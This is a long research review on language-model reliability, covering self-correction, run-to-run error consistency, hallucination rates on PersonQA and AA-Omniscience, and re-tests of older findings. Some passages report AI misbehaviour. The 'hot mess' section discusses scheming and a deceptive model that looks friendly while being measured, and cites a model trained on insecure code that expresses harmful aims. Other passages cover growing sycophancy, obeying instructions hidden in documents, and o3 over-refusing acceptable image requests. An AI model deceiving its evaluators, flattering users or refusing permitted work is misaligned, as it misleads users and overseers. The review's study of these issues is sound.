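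The five reasoning models gained no more from revising their work than the other three. The study reports average gains of 3.6 percentage points for the reasoning models and 11.1 for the others, but these don't match its results for the individual models, which average 21.6 points in each group.

This experiment shows that a model can restate a rule correctly and then break it again, failing to act on its own conclusions. It can't show that self-review makes models worse, because the models' scores could only rise. Outside judges identified the failed answers for the models, which revised only those. The judges' decisions also agreed only moderately with those of people who checked a sample.

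### Clinging to an answer and giving way to criticism

A model that reviews its work can be too reluctant to change its first answer or too ready to drop it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both faults in the same models. They asked each model to choose between two latitudes for a city, then asked again. The second prompt either showed or hid the model's first answer. It could also include advice that the researchers had made up and attributed to another model with a stated accuracy.

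Google's Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when its first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible, although seeing that answer gave it no new evidence about the city in the question. When its first answer was visible and it got no advice, it never changed its answer, and its confidence was 21 percentage points too high.

Advice against its answer had the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 80% sure of option B, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time picks option A. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence in B should become

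(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

so it should keep its answer. With its first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell by an average of 2.6 times as much as it should have. A fall that large would take the model in this example from 80% to about 36%, and it would switch to A. Gemma gave supporting advice almost exactly the right weight.

These results help explain why the wording of a review prompt matters so much. After a neutral request, a model may keep a wrong answer, while a prompt that hints at a mistake may affect the model like advice against its answer. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, one round of review lowered Llama-2's maths score from 62% to 58% when the prompt asked it to verify its answer, and to 43.5% when the prompt asked it to report any serious problems.

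Most of the detailed results come from one small model, though GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see. Newer models seem less likely to change their answers when criticized. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) found that they rarely abandon answers they can work out for themselves.

### Recovering from planted errors

If self-conditioning made early mistakes very hard to recover from, planting a wrong step in a solution would usually make the final answer wrong. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this in *Fragile Thoughts* by giving 13 models the first few steps of solutions to school maths problems, with the result of one calculation changed. The models had to finish the solutions, and the planted text contained no warning of an error.

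| Model | Right with correct steps | Right with a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 98% |

In one problem, the researchers changed 42 + 14 = 56 to 42 + 14 = 54, and GPT-4o mini carried on from 54 and got the wrong answer. In another, they changed 40 − 7 = 33 to 40 − 7 = 89, and Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the error, recalculated and got the right answer. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that models without reasoning training could also recover from planted errors.

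Other changes were harder for the large models. When the steps switched units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99% to 91%. However, some questions didn't specify a unit, so the scoring may have counted some reasonable answers as wrong.

Large models can therefore detect and correct a simple arithmetic error without a separate review. Their own mistakes are probably harder to catch, because those mistakes were plausible enough for the model to write. A large model would almost never make a planted error such as 40 − 7 = 89.

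### Self-review in newer models

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on a range of tasks and found that review usually helped, so the results from 2026 don't support a general claim that self-review makes models worse. The gains were largest on satisfiability problems, in which a model must assign "true" or "false" to each variable in a logical formula so that the whole formula is true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model only has to substitute its values into the formula.

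| Model and task | Right before review | Right after review | Repaired, out of all questions | Spoiled, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, satisfiability | 97.0% | 100% | 3.0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, open-ended reasoning | 35.3% | 47.0% | 14.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, multiple-choice reasoning | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
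| Gemini 2.5 Pro, multiple-choice expert questions | 34.2% | 35.4% | 10.6% | 9.3% |

On the multiple-choice questions, overall scores changed little, even though models switched many answers. On the expert questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro made over a quarter of its right answers wrong, but it corrected slightly more answers than it made wrong. It seems to have replaced some guesses with others. Models can also revise out of habit. In a word-association game, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

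Stav and colleagues did not check whether using the extra computation for fresh attempts would have worked better. Huang and colleagues had made a related comparison with GPT-3.5 on maths problems. Having several copies of the model debate each problem scored 83.0% with nine responses per problem, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

In other tests, review made little difference. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), GPT-5.2's score fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on a second pass, and GPT-5-mini's fell from 96.8% to 96.4%. Scores varied by about as much between runs. In *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026), self-review changed each model's score by at most five questions in 500.

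Models that already check their work may gain little from reviewing it again. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that reviewing its own code helped GPT-5.5 but not Claude Opus 4.7. Claude took 86 seconds to write a first draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5, so Claude had probably already caught most of the errors it could find by rereading.

Open-ended judgement remains difficult even for frontier models. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) asked five of them to choose between two plans for a research project, one proposed by an AI agent and the other based on a senior researcher's correction. The second plan counted as the right choice. The researchers selected 248 cases on which models' choices varied, so the scores don't show how well models make research decisions in general.

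The models chose correctly 39.2% of the time at first, 44.0% after one review and 42.3% after two. The first review corrected 422 wrong choices and changed 302 right ones to wrong. Changing choices at random would also have raised the score, because it started below the 50% expected from a coin toss. By these figures, the models reversed about 28% of their wrong choices and 31% of their right ones, so they were no better than chance at picking out the choices that needed to change.

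### Review with an outside check

An outside check gives the model information it didn't have. A unit test, for instance, runs a program on an input and compares the output with the correct one. If a perfect check had flagged only the 200 wrong answers in the worked example, the model would have kept all 800 right answers and repaired 60 of the wrong ones. It would have scored 860 instead of 780 without getting any better at repairing errors.

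*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports gains of 15–31% from self-correction when a verifier that knew the right answers flagged the errors. The checks available in practice are less complete. A program can pass every unit test and still fail on an untested input, and a faulty test can lead a model to break code that worked. A proof checker guarantees that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem expresses what the user meant.

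A second language model is a much weaker check than either. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* looked at 22 questions that Ministral-8B had answered correctly and Qwen3-8B had answered incorrectly. Ministral-8B kept all 22 correct answers when it reviewed its own work. When it reviewed Qwen3-8B's answers to the same questions, it got all 22 wrong, and in 20 cases it adopted Qwen3-8B's answer.

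## Measuring how much a model's errors vary from run to run

Running a model several times and taking its most common answer will remove many of its mistakes if it is usually right and the mistakes vary, but it won't help if the model makes the same mistake every time. The difference also matters for safety, because a model that keeps failing in the same way may be pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend, while one that fails differently each time is more like a machine that breaks down at random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of models' error is consistent and how much varies from run to run, and how the balance changes with longer reasoning and larger models.

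### Splitting error into bias and variance

The method rests on a standard result in statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around their average. Hägele and colleagues then define

error-incoherence = total variance over all questions ÷ total error over all questions

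A score of 0 means that the model repeats the same mistakes on every run, and a score of 1 means that all its error comes from variation between runs.

Suppose a question has two options, with a right answer scored as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The error of a single answer is its squared distance from 1. A model that is right in 9 runs out of 10 has an average score of 0.9, so its bias² is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. Its variance is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, which is nine tenths of its total error of 0.10.

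| Right answers in 10 runs | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

For a single question of this kind, error-incoherence equals the share of right answers, so a high score doesn't mean a model is bad. The models in the second and last rows have the same variance and differ only in which answer they usually give.

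### How consistency changed with length and size

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The tasks included hard science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether a model objects to being switched off. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. On the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers also varied the example questions in the prompt, so some of the variation came from the prompt rather than chance.

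They scored coding by the share of tests that each attempt passed, using the squared errors above. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used a logarithmic version of the measure, and reported similar patterns with squared errors. In the main science tests, the commercial models gave a probability for each option, so a model that was unsure could divide the probability among several options instead of picking one at random.

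The clearest finding is that a model's errors were less consistent on questions it reasoned about for longer. The same was true of coding tasks that took more actions. On one safety question about being disconnected, which the researchers chose as an extreme case, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every run.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but larger models in Meta's Llama 3 family weren't less consistent than smaller ones on the hardest general-knowledge questions.

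In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models ended up closer to the target, and bias fell faster than variance as model size increased. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right goal before they learn to pursue it reliably.

Larger reasoning budgets made errors slightly more consistent in every commercial model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers had a larger effect. If the answers are independent, averaging n of them divides the variance by n and leaves the bias unchanged:

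error-incoherence after averaging = (variance ÷ n) ÷ (bias² + variance ÷ n)

Averaging nine answers from the model that is right 9 times in 10 cuts the variance from 0.09 to 0.01 and the error from 0.10 to 0.02, so error-incoherence falls from 0.9 to 0.5. For the model that is right once in 10 runs, the error falls only from 0.90 to 0.82. Averaging is also impractical for an agent whose actions can't be undone, such as one that sends payments.

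Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their summary gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. They would therefore worry relatively more about developers accidentally rewarding the wrong goal during training.

### The survey behind the hypothesis

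The phrase "hot mess" comes from an earlier blog post by one of the researchers, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Many fears about superintelligent AI assume it would single-mindedly pursue one goal. Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and asked 14 acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience or machine learning to help test the idea.

Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. (One person both wrote a list and ranked intelligence.) Among living creatures, organizations and AI models alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent were generally ranked as less coherent.

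This is weak evidence because it records the opinions of 11 people, not the behaviour of the entities. The rankings of intelligence were similar, but those of coherence differed widely, perhaps because the instructions described coherence in several ways. One description was how well a single fixed goal explained an entity's behaviour, and another was how far the entity avoided undermining itself. A thermostat is more coherent than Google by the first description, but not necessarily by the second, because a company can have many goals that do not conflict.

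Smarter creatures may also seem less coherent because we understand them less well. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone but do more things that we can't explain. He calls the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive.

### Whether longer reasoning causes the inconsistency

Hard questions tend to draw longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also split each model's attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half. Errors were much less consistent in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same in both.

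This comparison rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it isn't an intervention. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the options seem plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions and reveal little about the models.

Another possibility is that a model writes more when an attempt is going badly. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at greater length on attempts where it struggled more, while Qwen3 tended to write at length no matter how easily it reached the answer. Since Qwen3's errors were also less consistent in its longer attempts, struggling probably isn't the whole explanation.

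The reasoning-budget experiment directly changed how much reasoning was requested. Asking for more mostly had the opposite effect, making errors slightly more consistent. An unusually long chain of reasoning may therefore be a useful warning that an answer is unstable, but the evidence doesn't show that making a model think longer causes its errors to vary more. Gema and colleagues found a similar contrast for accuracy with zebra puzzles.

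### Why a more accurate model can score worse

The finding about size depends heavily on the choice of measure. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) applied the logarithmic version to invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column of the table gives the squared-error results for the same answers.

| Right answers | First wrong option | Second wrong option | Error-incoherence, logarithmic | Error-incoherence, squared |
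|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.50 |

When the score is calculated with logarithms, a model that is right eight times out of nine scores higher than one that chooses evenly among the options. This version counts almost all the error as variance whenever the right answer is the most common one. The problem is most serious when each answer is a single letter, as in the tests of model size, and less serious for the commercial models that gave probabilities.

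Adding up variance and error across many questions creates a further problem with either version. Suppose a weak model always gets five two-option questions wrong and gets five others right 9 times in 10. Its total variance is 0.45 and its total error is 5.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.08. A stronger model always gets the first five questions right and matches the weak model on the other five. Its total error is 0.5, so its error-incoherence is 0.9, even though it changes its answers no more often than the weak model.

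Graham and colleagues then re-analysed the original data on Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 with four other measures, including how often two answers to the same question differ and how often a model fails a question it usually gets right. On all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. The result was the same on the science questions.

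Both sets of results can be true. Larger models change their answers less often, but their consistent mistakes decrease even faster, so a larger share of their remaining errors is inconsistent. How often a model's answers change is the more useful measure for predicting whether it will give the same answer tomorrow. Error-incoherence is more useful for predicting what its failures will look like.

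The finding about length is harder to explain this way. Models were less accurate on the questions they reasoned about for longer, and lower accuracy by itself would tend to reduce error-incoherence. But both the variance and its share of the error rose with length.

### Inconsistent answers and missing goals

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, argued that the technical measure has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would have very high error-incoherence but also be extremely capable, and RobertM saw no reason to conclude that it couldn't pursue a harmful goal.

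One of the paper's authors replied that such a model would still be safer, because any unintended goal would be less likely to stay the same from run to run. A model that schemed against its developers would consistently produce outcomes they didn't want, which would count as bias. In a separate exchange, RobertM wrote that a deceptive model could look friendly but inconsistent for as long as researchers were measuring it. That seems right, because the measure covers only what a model does in the test.

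The authors accepted some of the criticism. One agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. They also revised their summary to describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

An agent can also vary its behaviour because variation serves its goal. For example, the best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a skilled opponent is to choose at random. Graham and colleagues point to two other innocent causes of variation. A model may interpret an unclear question differently on different runs, or it may have no preference between the options. In one experiment they cite, researchers gave GPT-4o a neutral option when it compared the lives of people from different countries, and it chose that option every time. This casts some doubt on the exchange rate between American and Japanese lives that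 Mazeika and colleagues inferred from forced choices.

Potash reworded questions to separate noise from lasting contradictions in models' probabilities. Suppose a model's other answers imply that a claim is 78% likely. If three wordings of a direct question produce 75%, 78% and 81%, the answers are noisy but average 78%. If they produce 85%, 86% and 87%, the answers vary less, but all three contradict the implied 78%.

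To rule out ambiguity and indifference as far as possible, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. They then calculated

effective number of positions = exp(−sum, over all positions, of share of answers × ln share of answers)

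If all 20 answers agree, the result is 1. If one answer contradicts the other 19, the result is about 1.22, and an even split between two positions gives 2. The 16 ordinary models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.4, averaged about 1.06. This is good evidence that current models rarely contradict themselves on clear questions. However, the researchers turned reasoning off or set it to low in every model that had it, so they did not test long reasoning.

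A version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4 positions. When asked who it was, it described five incompatible identities over 20 runs, whereas the original GPT-4.1 always took the same position. Models like this one express harmful aims even in conversations unrelated to code, so safety researchers have used them to study misalignment. A model's behaviour can therefore be both harmful and inconsistent, and a model that states a harmful goal in one run may not hold it in the next.

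### Newer models and longer tasks

Newer models answer much more consistently when given the same simple choice repeatedly. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) had models choose between an even chance of 20 points or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 points. They asked about each amount 50 times and estimated the guaranteed amount that a model considered as good as the gamble. This estimate varied less with nearly every generation from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and it varied less for larger models than for smaller ones.

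Among current models, the standard deviation was 0.002 points for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 0.030 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.034 for Grok 4.6, but 0.312 for Claude Opus 5. By these figures, Opus 5 was the least stable of the four, although the study's text describes it as the most stable. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the average payoff. Newer models may not be steadier on tasks without a simple calculation.

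Agents that take many actions are much less consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each of a set of research and customer-service tasks. They scored consistency on each task as

outcome consistency = (2 × share of runs that succeed − 1)²

A model scores 1 if it succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Consistency was low for all the models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that this is because larger models can approach a task in more ways. Some smaller models may also score well because they fail the same tasks every time.

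In this study, reasoning models generally had higher overall reliability scores than models without reasoning. The score covers rewording, faults in tools and stated confidence as well as variation from run to run. Their advantage in reliability was smaller than their advantage in accuracy.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an agent using GPT-5 to operate a computer completed about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% in all ten. The agent therefore failed about 22% of tasks every time and had mixed results on the other 42%. Repeated attempts could help with that 42% if the agent had a way to recognize success.

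Small differences early in a run can have large effects later. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and that these differences then grew into separate strategies. This happened even at the setting meant to remove randomness from word choice. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents using office software, found the most variation on complex tasks involving several applications, where an agent has more decisions to make.

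Even so, the failures aren't purely random. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) compared pairs of runs on the same task. On one measure of similarity, pairs of successful runs scored 0.95 and pairs of failed runs scored 0.40, so failed runs varied more but still had something in common.

Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, found both kinds of failure in a single task. They asked ChatGPT Codex 5.2 for 20 separate programs to estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 simulated datasets, a task from a 2016 competition for statisticians. Three programs didn't run, and eight did about as well as the middle of the original field. Two had typical errors more than 100 billion times the normal spread of the outcome. None of the 20 used Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has consistently been among the best for this task. Choosing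 the best of several programs would therefore have avoided the enormous errors, but it wouldn't have produced a program that used this method.

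## Failure rates of released models and re-tests of older findings

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, that hallucinated more than its earlier reasoning model, o1. OpenAI (2025) reported this in the models' system card, a developer's report on how it tested a new model and what problems it found. The clearest results came from PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts.

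OpenAI reported an accuracy and a hallucination rate for each model. The two never add up to more than 100%, so both are probably shares of all questions, and the rest are questions the model declined to answer. The last three columns of the table depend on that assumption.

| Model, on PersonQA | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong share of answers given | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
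|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world and tend to hallucinate more. It said o3 got its result because it makes more claims overall, and so more accurate and more false ones, but that finding the cause would take more research.

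The figures fit that explanation. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and got 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It is the better model for a user only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one. The gap was smaller on SimpleQA, where o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong and o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong. o1 already attempted about nine in ten of those questions, so o3 could add few errors by answering questions that o1 had declined.

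The choice of formula changes which model looks worst. O4-mini gave the most wrong answers, but o3 has the highest rate in the last column because it rarely declined to answer.

### Why comparing products can't isolate reasoning

OpenAI trained all three models to reason, using reinforcement learning on chains of thought, so these results don't compare a model that reasons with one that doesn't. At most, they could show that more of this training, or a different kind, makes a model answer too readily.

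Even that conclusion is uncertain, because OpenAI also built o3 to use tools such as web search and Python while reasoning, and o3 may differ from o1 in size, data and rewards. A model trained to look things up might answer more readily even when it has nothing to search, much as gpt-oss-20b planned to consult a website it couldn't reach. To separate these causes, researchers would need copies of one model that differ in a single respect, as in the training experiments on small open models.

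Other results in the same system card suggest that how often a model declines to answer depends on the kind of question. One test of social bias includes ambiguous questions, where the correct response is that the text doesn't contain the answer. O3 was right on 94% of these and o1 on 96%, although o3 was much less likely than o1 to decline questions it couldn't answer from memory.

o3 refused too many requests for images. In a test that used deliberately tricky prompts, 55% of the acceptable requests got past OpenAI's filters and o3's own refusals, compared with 86% for GPT-4o with the same filters. Because o3 refused too rarely in another test, both results are easier to explain by what OpenAI trained it to refuse than by a general effect of reasoning.

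OpenAI has since taken o3 and o4-mini out of production. Its later small reasoning model GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini. According to the system card, o4-mini got 79% of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini got 21% wrong in a test by Kalai and colleagues and 41% wrong in a test by Zhao and colleagues, who used a different prompt. In both tests, it got about as many questions right as o4-mini had.

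### Current models on obscure facts

More recent results come from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which covers fields such as law, health and software engineering and gives each model a net score of right answers minus wrong ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, only three of the models tested scored above zero, and the rest were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By late 2026 the leading model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a net score of 67 out of 100.

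The improvement is probably larger than it looks, because in October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, which lowered most models' net scores. Its hallucination rate should be less affected, because it is calculated only from questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Deleting a question that a model gets right lowers the model's accuracy without changing its hallucination rate. Memorization is also unlikely to explain the high scores, since net scores on the published and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

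The rankings list Claude Fable 5.2 at several settings, so the same model can be compared across them. The settings seem to correspond to how much it reasons. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Claude Fable 5.2 | Right | Net score | Wrong | Wrong share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | 57% |
| Extra high | 78% | 65 | 13% | 59% |
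| Maximum | 79% | 67 | 12% | 57% |

Because the published figures are rounded, the share of wrong answers could be off by a percentage point and the final column by about six. Even so, the model got slightly more questions right at the higher settings without an obvious increase in errors. Zhao and colleagues got a worse result with GPT-5, whose errors rose by 9 points when it reasoned for longer. But all three settings here are high, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the model goes from no reasoning to some.

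Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting and Gemini 4 Argon at its high setting, have the lowest hallucination rates, both at 4%. Neither is among the top three for net score, so Gemini 4 Carbon's net score can't be above 64, and it got at most about 66% of the questions right. It must have declined or only partly answered about a third of the questions or more, and answered no more than about 4% of them wrongly.

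Which of the two models is better depends on how much errors matter. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting scores 79 − 3 × 12 = 43. Gemini 4 Carbon would beat that if it gets more than about 49% of the questions right. If errors and right answers count equally, Claude is ahead.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate, 8%, and its name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters. If the Gemini models' settings control reasoning as they appear to, their low rate is still good evidence that training a model to reason need not make it guess. Google may have achieved it by rewarding refusals, by changing the data or in some other way, and the benchmark doesn't show which.

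A model that can search the web still needs an accurate estimate of what it can answer from memory. *AA-Omniscience* points out that a poorly calibrated model will call tools when it doesn't need them and fail to call them when it does. Artificial Analysis thinks guessing is sometimes acceptable, because a failed attempt to write new software can still be useful, unlike a made-up fact.

### Re-testing 50 findings

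Language models are changing so quickly that a result from 2023 or 2025 may no longer be true. To measure how quickly results go out of date, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026.

For each finding, they fitted a trend line to show how the effect changed with a model's release date. They then compared the trend's value on 30 September 2026 with the original result:

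relative effect = size of the effect in current models ÷ size of the effect in the original study

A value of 1 means the effect is as strong as it ever was, and 0 means it has disappeared. Queen and Zou call a finding expired if the value is 0.2 or less. In 2023, for instance, researchers found that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied for short literature reviews were fake. If the effect is measured as the share of fake references, that finding expires once the trend falls to 11%.

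That threshold is generous. If 11% of a model's references were fake, a list of 20 would be entirely genuine only about one time in ten. *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026), a blog post about the study, reports that the best current models invent references at a rate at or near zero, though some others still invent them.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters; arithmetic in unfamiliar number bases; missing facts in the middle of long texts; abandoning right answers when challenged |
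| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Failing on reversed questions; inventing software packages; hallucinating about specialized subjects; obeying instructions hidden in a document |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Models favouring their own work when they act as judges; praise that follows the user's preference; picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Five of the nine findings about reasoning no longer hold, nor do six of the eleven about flattery and deception. GPT-3.5 gave up many right answers when asked to review them, but Queen and Zou found that newer models mostly keep their right answers when challenged. Models still have trouble with reversed questions, like the one about which band first played at the Boardwalk, though less than before.

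The fastest change they found was in overthinking. Models stopped reasoning at length about simple sums within about six weeks of the first description of the habit, according to Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a report on the study for the Russian magazine TechInsider. Findings that expired took about 16 months on average to do so. At the other extreme, models' stereotyped descriptions of Black women as "resilient" lasted for more than three years.

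The figure of six weeks is probably imprecise, because it depends on where a trend line through 20 models crosses a threshold, and a few models released at the right moment could shift it by months. It also concerns wasted effort rather than wrong answers. Gema and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from longer thinking on ordinary arithmetic even in 2025, so the disappearance of this habit doesn't show whether longer thinking still causes errors on their harder tasks.

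The study may also overstate how fast faults in general disappear, because Queen and Zou chose widely cited findings, and developers read widely cited papers. A company whose model has been mocked for miscounting the letters in "strawberry" has a strong reason to fix that fault before others. Less famous faults may last longer. A finding can also expire overall while the effect stays strong in some models, so users of older or smaller models may still run into it.

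The three findings that grew stronger are more worrying, because greater ability did not fix them. Praising whatever the user likes is a failure of epistemic rationality, since someone's liking for a poem is weak evidence of how good it is. Gubailovsky connects flattery to training. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, a few days after releasing it, because users complained that the chatbot responded enthusiastically even to their harmful ideas. The company admitted that it had relied too much on users' immediate approval in training the model. As with the reward for guessing, the model learned what its developers had rewarded rather than what they wanted.

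The result on random numbers may be a side effect of greater consistency. A model asked to pick a random number from 1 to 10 should choose each about a tenth of the time over many runs. Newer models are more consistent when repeatedly given the same choice between a gamble and a sure payment. That is good when a question has one best answer, but similar consistency would make them worse at choosing at random. This is a guess, since Queen and Zou measured the effect but not its cause.

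Many researchers use language models to grade the answers of other models. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own writing, can distort these comparisons.

### How old the tested models are

Academic publishing makes the problem worse. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) measured the age of the models tested in 1,845 published comparisons, most of them journal articles. The median model was 474 days (15.6 months) old when the study appeared online. Within about the same time, 15 months from publication, most of the findings that Queen and Zou re-tested had either expired or become much weaker.

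The delay grew quickly and then levelled off. In 2023, only 16% of the comparisons used a model at least a year old. The share rose to 76% in 2024 and was 69% in 2026, according to *When Technology Outruns Science*. Papers posted online before peer review use newer models. In 2024, the median model was 226 days old in those papers, compared with 504 days in journal articles.

Turner gives the example of a study published in PLOS One in April 2026, which reported that doctoral students consistently did better than generative AI on fill-in-the-blank and long-answer questions. The AI was GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The journal received the paper in December 2025, so the researchers had probably done much of the work well before then. Their results may be accurate for GPT-4o but a poor guide to what a student can get from a chatbot today.

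Much of the evidence that reasoning can cause failures comes from models from 2024 and 2025. If those results change as the 50 findings re-tested by Queen and Zou did, most of the effects will be weaker in current models, about four in ten will have mostly disappeared, and a few will be stronger. This is only a rough guide to any one result, because the 50 findings were chosen because they were well known, and only nine concerned reasoning.

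### Near-perfect scores on physics calculations

Some current models are highly reliable on demanding problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less, but experts in neighbouring fields would take much longer. Each answer was a number or series of numbers that a model couldn't easily guess.

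In one problem, a model had to calculate a property of an extended black hole in four-dimensional spacetime. It was expected to find an earlier paper on the five-dimensional case, adapt its equations, and write a program that could solve them and handle the points where they break down. Someone who had co-written the earlier paper took about a day to do this.

The researchers gave each of five agents (models combined with software that lets them use tools) two attempts at every problem, one with web search and one without. They set each model's reasoning effort to its maximum.

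| Model | Right out of 50, with web search | Right out of 50, without | Tokens written per problem, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | 143,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | 194,000 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of $2.33 per problem. With one attempt at each problem, its true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the experts then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and GPT-6 Astra's answers were correct. At this level of accuracy, errors in the answer key can limit a test as much as the model's own errors.

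With web search, the model missed only one problem, which every other model also missed. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the solution involved a somewhat loose reading of the question.

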